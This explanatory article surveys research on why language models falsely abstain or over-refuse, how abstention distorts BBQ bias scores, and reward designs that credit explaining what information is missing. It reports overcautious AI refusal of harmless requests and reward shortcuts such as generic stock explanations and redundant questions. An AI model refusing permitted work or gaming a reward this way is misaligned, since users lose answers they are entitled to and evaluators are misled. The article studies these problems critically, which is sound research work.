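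*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, a November 2026 paper on training models to reason about written principles, reports a similar trade-off with a more favourable balance. Without special instructions, a model got 25.7% of ambiguous questions and 86.9% of disambiguated ones right. With a list of safety principles in its prompt, it got 92.4% and 48.8% right. The gap between its abstention rates on the two kinds of question rose from at most 25.7 points to at least 41.2, so the principles made its abstentions depend more on the evidence, but it still failed more than half of the questions that the passage settled.

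Strong models have a milder version of the problem. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model answered every ambiguous question correctly but only 84.6% of the disambiguated ones, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The summary doesn't show how many of those errors were abstentions.

### Why answering less improves the bias score

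BBQ also has a bias score for each version. Both scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. On disambiguated questions, the score is $2b-1$, where $b$ is the share of stereotype-fitting answers among those that name someone.

For ambiguous questions, BBQ multiplies the same expression by the error rate. Since abstaining is the only correct response, the error rate is the share $a$ of questions on which the model names someone, and the score is

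$$s_{\text{AMB}} = a\,(2b-1)$$

Suppose a model names someone in 80 of 100 ambiguous questions and 60 of those answers fit the stereotype. Then $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.75$ and the score is 0.40. If a new prompt makes the model name someone in only 20 questions, and 15 of those answers fit the stereotype, the score falls to 0.10. The share of answers that fit the stereotype is still 75%, so the score fell only because the model named someone less often. A model that always abstains scores 0.

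The lower score is a real improvement on the ambiguous questions, where any guess is an error. But it isn't evidence that the model has become less inclined to stereotype. The disambiguated score ignores abstentions, so neither bias score penalises false abstention. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) explicitly counts a model that always chooses "unknown" as unbiased. *DeFrame* (2026), which tests a method for reducing bias, uses only BBQ's ambiguous questions and counts safety disclaimers as "unknown" answers. That test can't distinguish a model that checks the evidence from one that refuses to discuss social groups.

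In *Beyond Bias Scores* (October 2026), Li, Song and colleagues separated the two parts of the ambiguous score. They reduced bias by removing a direction from the model's activations, much as Fein and colleagues did for hedging. The table shows three of the 11 categories for Qwen2.5-7B, before and after the removal. The stereotype shares can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Category | Named someone | Answers that fit the stereotype | Ambiguous score |
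|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 89.2%, 54.2% | 70.9%, 51.8% | 0.373, 0.020 |
| Age | 97.9%, 65.2% | 67.6%, 57.7% | 0.344, 0.101 |
| Religion | 84.5%, 48.5% | 54.4%, 57.4% | 0.075, 0.072 |

For religion, the score improved slightly even though the remaining answers fitted the stereotype more often. For age, answering less often would by itself have lowered the score to 0.229, accounting for almost half of the improvement.

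The ambiguous score fell in all 11 categories, by an average of 0.143, while the disambiguated score fell in only eight, and by an average of 0.020. In a check of six categories, the change made the model switch to "unknown" on 23.1% of ambiguous questions and 20.8% of disambiguated ones, so the increase in abstention hardly depended on the evidence.

Most reported reductions in bias may still be real. Li and colleagues tried 99 configurations, and the answer rate accounted for more than half of the change in score in 17% of them and for all of it in 11%. Llama-3.2-3B's answer rate barely changed, but its disambiguated score fell in all six categories tested. A different direction shifted Qwen's preference four times as much and its answer rate only a fourteenth as much. Reducing bias therefore doesn't have to cause false abstention, but a developer needs to report the answer rate to show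 that it hasn't.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

A model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process also declines a question it could answer, but because it misjudges the danger rather than the evidence. Researchers call this over-refusal. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions about images, separates over-refusal from misjudging the evidence by labeling each refusal as based on evidence, based on safety or lacking a clear reason.

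Over-refusal seems to arise because safety training generalises too far. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a small model during safety training and found that it began refusing harmless requests early on. The model represents harmless requests that sound harmful similarly to harmful ones, so training it to refuse harmful requests makes it more likely to refuse both. Irrelevant features of the prompt can also increase over-refusal. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), attaching a blank image made models refuse more of the harmless requests that sounded toxic, but not more of the neutral ones.

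An average score over many subjects can hide severe over-refusal in one of them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, describes tests of Claude Fable 5 by the company Vals AI. When a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the combined score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 93.18%. Counting the refusals as failures reduced it to 55.56%. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

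Models seem to represent refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety in overlapping ways, so training against one kind may affect the other. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared requests about things a model could not know with requests it should refuse as unsafe, each matched with an answerable version. In six models, the two reasons for refusing shifted the activations in similar directions, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 (1 means identical). Teaching safety refusals before knowledge refusals substantially reduced correct answers to knowledge questions, while the reverse order preserved them.

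Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, changed the activations of a 4-billion-parameter model. When they suppressed the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, the model named an actress for a nonexistent film character that it had previously said it didn't recall. But suppressing the direction for ambiguous questions barely affected refusals of harmful requests. Of their categories, ambiguous questions are the closest to missing evidence, so reducing false abstention might do little harm to safety refusals.

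That is an extrapolation from a small model, and there is some evidence against it. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that changes meant to make a model more truthful can also make it easier to trick into answering harmful requests. The RAGferee reward models learned to favour justified abstentions but ranked responses to harmful requests no better than chance, so learning one kind of refusal doesn't guarantee learning the other. A developer who changes either behaviour therefore needs to test both.

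### The cost of a false abstention

Suppose the owner of the dog that was prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram adds that it weighs 12 kilograms. The prescribed dose is then 60 milligrams. If a model still replies that the dose depends on the weight, she has to do the calculation herself or call the vet.

The harm can also fall unevenly, because a prompt meant to reduce bias may cause false abstentions mainly on questions about social groups. Someone summarising a complaint of age discrimination might then be told that the document doesn't establish who lost the job, although it does.

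The total loss depends on how often the evidence is sufficient. BBQ has equal numbers of ambiguous and disambiguated questions, but in ordinary use the evidence may settle most questions. The table uses GPT-3.5-Turbo's results to estimate what the prompt against bias would gain and lose per thousand questions.

| Share of questions that are ambiguous | Errors avoided | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
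| 50% | 107 | 88 |
| 10% | 38 | 159 |

With BBQ's mix of ambiguous and unambiguous questions, the prompt removes more errors than correct answers. If only a tenth of the questions were ambiguous, it would remove about four correct answers for every error. That could still be worthwhile if an error does more than 4.2 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

Defenders of cautious models therefore reply that the right balance depends on the stakes. Anthropic makes this argument in its 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1, whose safeguards block some cybersecurity requests. Anthropic expected these safeguards to block fewer harmless requests than Claude Fable 5's did at launch, but more than the less capable Claude Opus 5's, because it wanted a wider safety margin for the stronger model.

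The reply is correct but incomplete, because abstaining can also do harm when the stakes are high. Delaying a patient's dose, for example, can be harmful, as can giving the wrong one. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, the confidence needed to justify answering is 0.9 when abstaining scores 0, but only 0.7 when abstaining loses 2 points.

A high threshold also gives little reason to abstain when the passage is short and clear. A model that reads such passages correctly 99% of the time should answer even at a threshold of 0.9.

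## Rewarding a response that says what is missing

A user who is told only "This cannot be determined" doesn't know whether to look for another document, ask someone or give up. Because the phrase is the same for every question, a model can also earn the reward by learning which kinds of question tend to be unanswerable, without comparing the question with the passage. To name the missing fact, the model has to write something different for each question, which an evaluator can check. A correct explanation is therefore better evidence that the model examined the question, but it isn't proof, since a model might learn that problems about speed usually lack a distance.

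A response can say more than "This cannot be determined" in at least three ways. The table shows each for the question about the colour of Jon's bicycle, when the passage lacks the sentence that decides the answer ("Mara's bicycle is red"). The last column covers the same response when the passage is complete.

| Response | Deciding sentence removed | Same response to the full passage |
|---|---|---|
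| Stating what is missing | "I can't tell, because the passage doesn't give the colour of Mara's bicycle." | False |
| Conditional answer | "If Mara's bicycle is red, Jon's is blue. If hers is blue, his is red." | True, but withholds the answer |
| Partial answer | "Jon's bicycle is either red or blue, but the passage doesn't settle which." | Half true |

An evaluator that checked only whether statements are true would accept the conditional answer on both versions of the passage, but the evaluator also has to prefer "Blue" when the deciding sentence is present. Partial answers are most useful for questions with several parts, such as those Mohammadi scored part by part.

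### How Abstain-R1 rewards an explanation

Liang and colleagues trained Abstain-R1 with a reward that depends partly on the explanation. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples, which DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, wrote based on parts of AbstentionBench. They then used reinforcement learning on altered and intact mathematics problems from the SUM dataset, about 30% of them unanswerable.

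| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", explanation not confirmed | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", explanation confirmed | – | 1 |

Every response in the required format also earns 1 point. A small verifier model checks each explanation by comparing it with a reference explanation of the main reason the problem has no reliable answer.

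This reward makes abstaining more worthwhile for a model that can say what is missing. Let $q$ be the chance that a question is unanswerable, and $c$ the chance that the verifier would then confirm the model's explanation. Abstaining earns an average of

$$q(0.3 + 0.7c) - (1-q) = q(1.3 + 0.7c) - 1$$

A hopeless guess earns 0, so abstaining beats it when

$$q > \frac{1}{1.3 + 0.7c}$$

A model whose explanations always fail should abstain only if it is more than 77% sure that the question is unanswerable. If its explanations always succeed, 50% is enough. A model that is certain a question has an answer should guess, as it should under plain accuracy grading.

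Liang and colleagues report six measures. For answerable questions, these are accuracy, the false-abstention rate, and accuracy on the questions the model attempted. For unanswerable questions, they are the abstention rate, the share of questions on which the model abstained and gave a correct explanation, and the share of abstentions that included a correct explanation. The table lists them in that order for Abstain-Test, a set of about 2,900 questions.

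| Model | Correct | False abstention | Correct when attempted | Abstained | Abstained and explained | Abstentions explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.8% | 18.8% | 60.1% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 6.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 71.9% | 68.1% | 55.1% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.9% | 11.5% | 81.2% | 56.9% | 30.7% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 10.9% | 87.3% | 58.4% | 50.1% | 85.8% |
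| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 85.9% | 52.2% | 46.5% | 89.1% |

Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, giving it a discrimination gap of −9.4 points. Training raised the gap to 47.7 points, about the same as DeepSeek-V3's 47.5. But the trained model, Abstain-R1, abstained on a fifth of answerable questions, almost twice DeepSeek-V3's rate.

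Abstain-Test is also an unusually favorable test for Abstain-R1, because the questions come from SUM's test problems and the same parts of AbstentionBench as the worked examples. The same pipeline also produced the reference explanations, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared way of describing what is missing. On Abstain-QA, which was not used in training, abstention on unanswerable questions rose only from 30.0% to 40.1%, while false abstention rose from 15.3% to 16.8%.

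The false abstentions occur mostly outside mathematics. On mathematics questions, the false abstention rate fell from 4.5% to 0.4%, while correct abstention rose from 6.4% to 68.6%. On questions of world knowledge, false abstention rose from 21.5% to 39.0% and accuracy fell from 42.5% to 37.0%. This is probably because the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, so the model never lost a point for declining an answerable question about anything else.

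### What the explanation reward added

Liang and colleagues also retrained the model with one component missing at a time.

| Training | Correct | False abstention | Abstained | Abstained and explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No worked examples | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No reinforcement learning | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
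| No reward for explanations | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No penalty for false abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |

The explanation reward helped only a little. It raised the share of unanswerable questions with a correct explanation by about 5 points, but false abstentions also rose by 3, and the discrimination gap hardly changed (47.3 points without the reward, 47.7 with it). The model learned to explain its abstentions mostly from the worked examples. Without them, it learned to abstain almost as often but could rarely say why, which shows that the bare phrase is much easier to learn than the explanation.

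The version trained without unanswerable questions is a better baseline than the untrained model for judging how much performance Abstain-R1 lost. Compared with that version, Abstain-R1's accuracy was 10 points lower, and the share of answerable questions it declined was 20 points higher.

A model that doesn't explain its abstention may still have detected that evidence was missing. Qwen2.5 7B explained its abstention correctly on only 2.3% of unanswerable questions. With five worked examples in the prompt, it did so on 36.7%, although it abstained about as often as before. The examples probably helped by showing what kind of explanation to give.

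The verifier used in training was strict. Liang and colleagues compared it with a stronger judge, o4-mini, on 174 explanations from SUM. The verifier accepted only two that o4-mini rejected, but it rejected 94 of the 153 that o4-mini accepted. This makes it hard for a bad explanation to earn the full reward, but it also gives many good ones 0.3 instead of 1. o4-mini matched human verdicts on 86 of 100 explanations and tended to be stricter than the human annotators. The two annotators had agreed with each other on 94 of the 100.

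### Grading conditional answers

Models seldom qualify an answer unless they are trained or instructed to. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, yet they answered directly in 80 to 95% of their ordinary responses. Supplying passages made them ask for clarification even less often.

Grading a conditional answer means checking its conditions too. *ConditionalQA* (2021) is a dataset of questions whose answers may hold only in certain circumstances. On its questions with conditional answers, accuracy fell by more than 90% when a response also had to give the right conditions. A newer benchmark, *CondAmbigQA* (2025), scores both the conditions and the answer under each one.

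*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trains a model to list interpretations of a question with an answer to each. For ambiguous questions, the reward is recall, the share of valid answers that the response includes. For the shortened bicycle passage, "red" alone would earn 0.5, and giving both colours with their conditions would earn 1. The method needs only the set of valid answers, which is easier to collect than written explanations. But recall doesn't fall when a response adds a spurious interpretation, so this reward needs a check on length or precision.

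In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward conditional answers to mathematics and logic problems with a missing premise. In one problem, a contestant attempts all ten questions and scores 29. In the original version, a correct answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2, so she got seven right. Without those values, a conditional answer would be that she got $(29 + 10b)/(a + b)$ right if a correct answer earns $a$ points and a wrong one loses $b$.

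About 30% of the training problems lack a premise. A judge sorts each response to these problems into one of five categories. Asking for the missing premise gets a reward of 1, a conditional answer gets 0.6, and an abstention gets 0.3. An answer based on a stated assumption gets −0.3, and one that invents the premise without saying so gets −1.

Tong and colleagues compared this reward with training that rewards only "I don't know" on the same incomplete problems. Their test gives a response 100 points for asking for the missing information, 75 for answering conditionally, 50 for abstaining, 25 for stating an assumption and 0 for making up the information without saying so.

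| Model and training | Incomplete problems, average points | School arithmetic, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answerable problems only | 8.7 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, five categories | 51.7 | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, answerable problems only | 5.3 | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, "I don't know" | 49.4 | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, five categories | 57.2 | 90.6% |

A model that abstained on every incomplete problem would score 50, so an average of 51.7 is only slightly better than plain abstention. The arithmetic results are more encouraging, since both Qwen models lost less accuracy with the richer reward, though a Llama model lost slightly more.

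Whether asking should rank above a conditional answer is also debatable. That ranking makes sense if the user knows the missing premise. But a reader who has only the shortened bicycle passage can't supply the colour of Mara's bicycle, and the conditional answer already gives them everything that follows from the text.

Sorting responses into categories is easier for a judge than checking explanations. GPT-5's categories matched those of human experts on about 98% of one sample and 95% of another. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that a judge and a human annotator agreed 98 to 100% of the time on whether responses to factual and ambiguous questions were acceptable. However, the five-category reward has no separate value for asking about the wrong fact.

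### Uncertainty that the user can reduce

HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, distinguishes missing information that the user could supply from information that nobody could. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, and GPT-4.1 checks whether a response meets them. For part of the benchmark, physicians also agreed on labels for the kind of uncertainty in each conversation.

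Reducible uncertainty comes from missing context or unclear phrasing, so a good response should say what information would help. Irreducible uncertainty means medicine has no clear answer. A third label marks conversations with no uncertainty, where asking for more information only delays the answer.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) examined how often physicians disagreed about whether a response met a criterion. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases with reducible uncertainty, 13.4% of those with only irreducible uncertainty and 13.2% of those with none. Disagreement was also higher in cases separately labelled as having insufficient context (35.3%) than in those with sufficient context (25.8%).

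People seem to find responses hardest to grade when information is missing, and a reward for saying what is missing needs reliable labels in those cases. However, the uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of the variation in how much graders disagree.

GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians 55 to 75% of the time, the same range as physicians' agreement with each other. These grades cover many qualities besides explanations, so the figures are not directly comparable with o4-mini's 86%. They do suggest that a judge can match people closely on short problems with one planted gap but have no firm standard to match in an open medical conversation, because physicians often disagree with each other.

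### Several valid gaps

A verifier that relies on one reference explanation can reject a good alternative. For the bicycle passage, the reference might be "The colour of Mara's bicycle is missing", but "The passage doesn't say who bought the blue one" is equally correct. A lenient verifier would accept both. The problem is worse when a question has two gaps and the reference mentions only one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may not recognise every valid explanation.

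Formal problems can avoid the need for a written reference. *QuestBench* (2025) uses logic and arithmetic problems in which a program can search for the fact needed to answer the question. For ordinary text, developers can list several gaps that a response may name. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) hides several facts and rewards a question that elicits any of them. The reward in *When and What to Ask* (2026) is 1 for asking about all the listed items, 0.8 for asking about only some, −0.8 for covering none and −2 for answering too early.

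A list of acceptable gaps can also encourage a model to ask about everything, since that will cover every item. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) limits this by separating essential requests from useful ones. A response that makes all the essential requests but prioritises them badly gets 3 out of 5. The rubric also gives credit for an essential request even when the patient can't supply the answer.

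### Explanations that fit every question

A model can also learn stock explanations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) includes a user who demands the final cause of a headache and refuses to give more information. The medical assistant replies that it can't make a diagnosis because causes range from dehydration and stress to migraines, infections and structural problems. The reply is sensible, but its list would fit almost any headache, so it is weak evidence that the assistant considered this user's case.

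Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, observed such shortcuts when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask about incomplete software bug reports. After fine-tuning on examples, the model often used generic templates or asked about details already in the report. For instance, a model could ask for a failed build's exit code when the report already included it. That question looks specific and the user can answer it, but the answer adds no new information.

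Their reward therefore checks each set of questions in four stages:

- Does the report already contain the answers?
- Do the questions repeat one another, or resemble those the model asks about other reports?
- Does the complete report contain the answers, so that a user could plausibly supply them?
- Do the questions concern the kinds of information that help most in fixing bugs?

A set of questions that fails one stage earns no reward from later stages, so the model can't earn reward for redundant questions just because the user can answer them.

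To test the questions, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave a coding agent a simulated user's replies to them. The agent fixed 22.4% of 250 bugs without asking anything and 41.6% with the complete reports. It fixed 36.8% with the trained model's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of three bugs, but the trained model asked 3.0 questions per report while GPT-5 asked 5.1. Without the check on whether a user could answer, the success rate was 24.4%.

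Another safeguard is to supply the fact that the model asked for and measure whether it helps. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards clarifying questions this way, using a log-likelihood ratio. In the bicycle example, learning that Mara's is red might raise the probability of "Blue" from 0.5 to 1, a log ratio of 0.69. Learning what the bicycle cost would leave the probability at 0.5, a log ratio of 0. The evaluator can do this without a reference explanation, but it needs a source for the missing fact, so the method can't be applied to questions that nobody can answer.

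A reward for useful information can still favour vague questions if it measures usefulness badly. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards a question by how much the reply changes the model's next action. A broad request such as "Could you tell me more?" may draw a long reply that changes that action a great deal. The method therefore gives this reward less weight when task success already separates good attempts from bad ones. With this adjustment, 12.4% of the turns in the top tenth by information reward were generic questions, compared with 31.2% without it.

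Penalties for unnecessary questions also need care, because a model can avoid them by making assumptions. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) penalises irrelevant or repeated questions and wrong assumptions. It scales the penalty for irrelevant questions so that assuming doesn't become the safer choice.

The test also needs complete questions. All 250 bug reports were incomplete, so they can't show whether the model would also report a gap when nothing was missing. *CLEAT* (2026) tests both vague and complete instructions. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. Other methods with similar asking rates differed considerably in how often they judged correctly.

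For explanations, using both versions of a passage gives a stricter check. Suppose a model lists the colour of Mara's bicycle, its price and the date of purchase as missing whenever it reads about bicycles. On the shortened passage, a lenient verifier accepts the list because the colour is indeed missing. On the full passage, the model wrongly lists the colour as missing and withholds the answer "Blue". An evaluator that gives credit only when the model gets both versions right would reject the stock list. It could also reject the superfluous items on the shortened passage by checking whether each one would change the answer.
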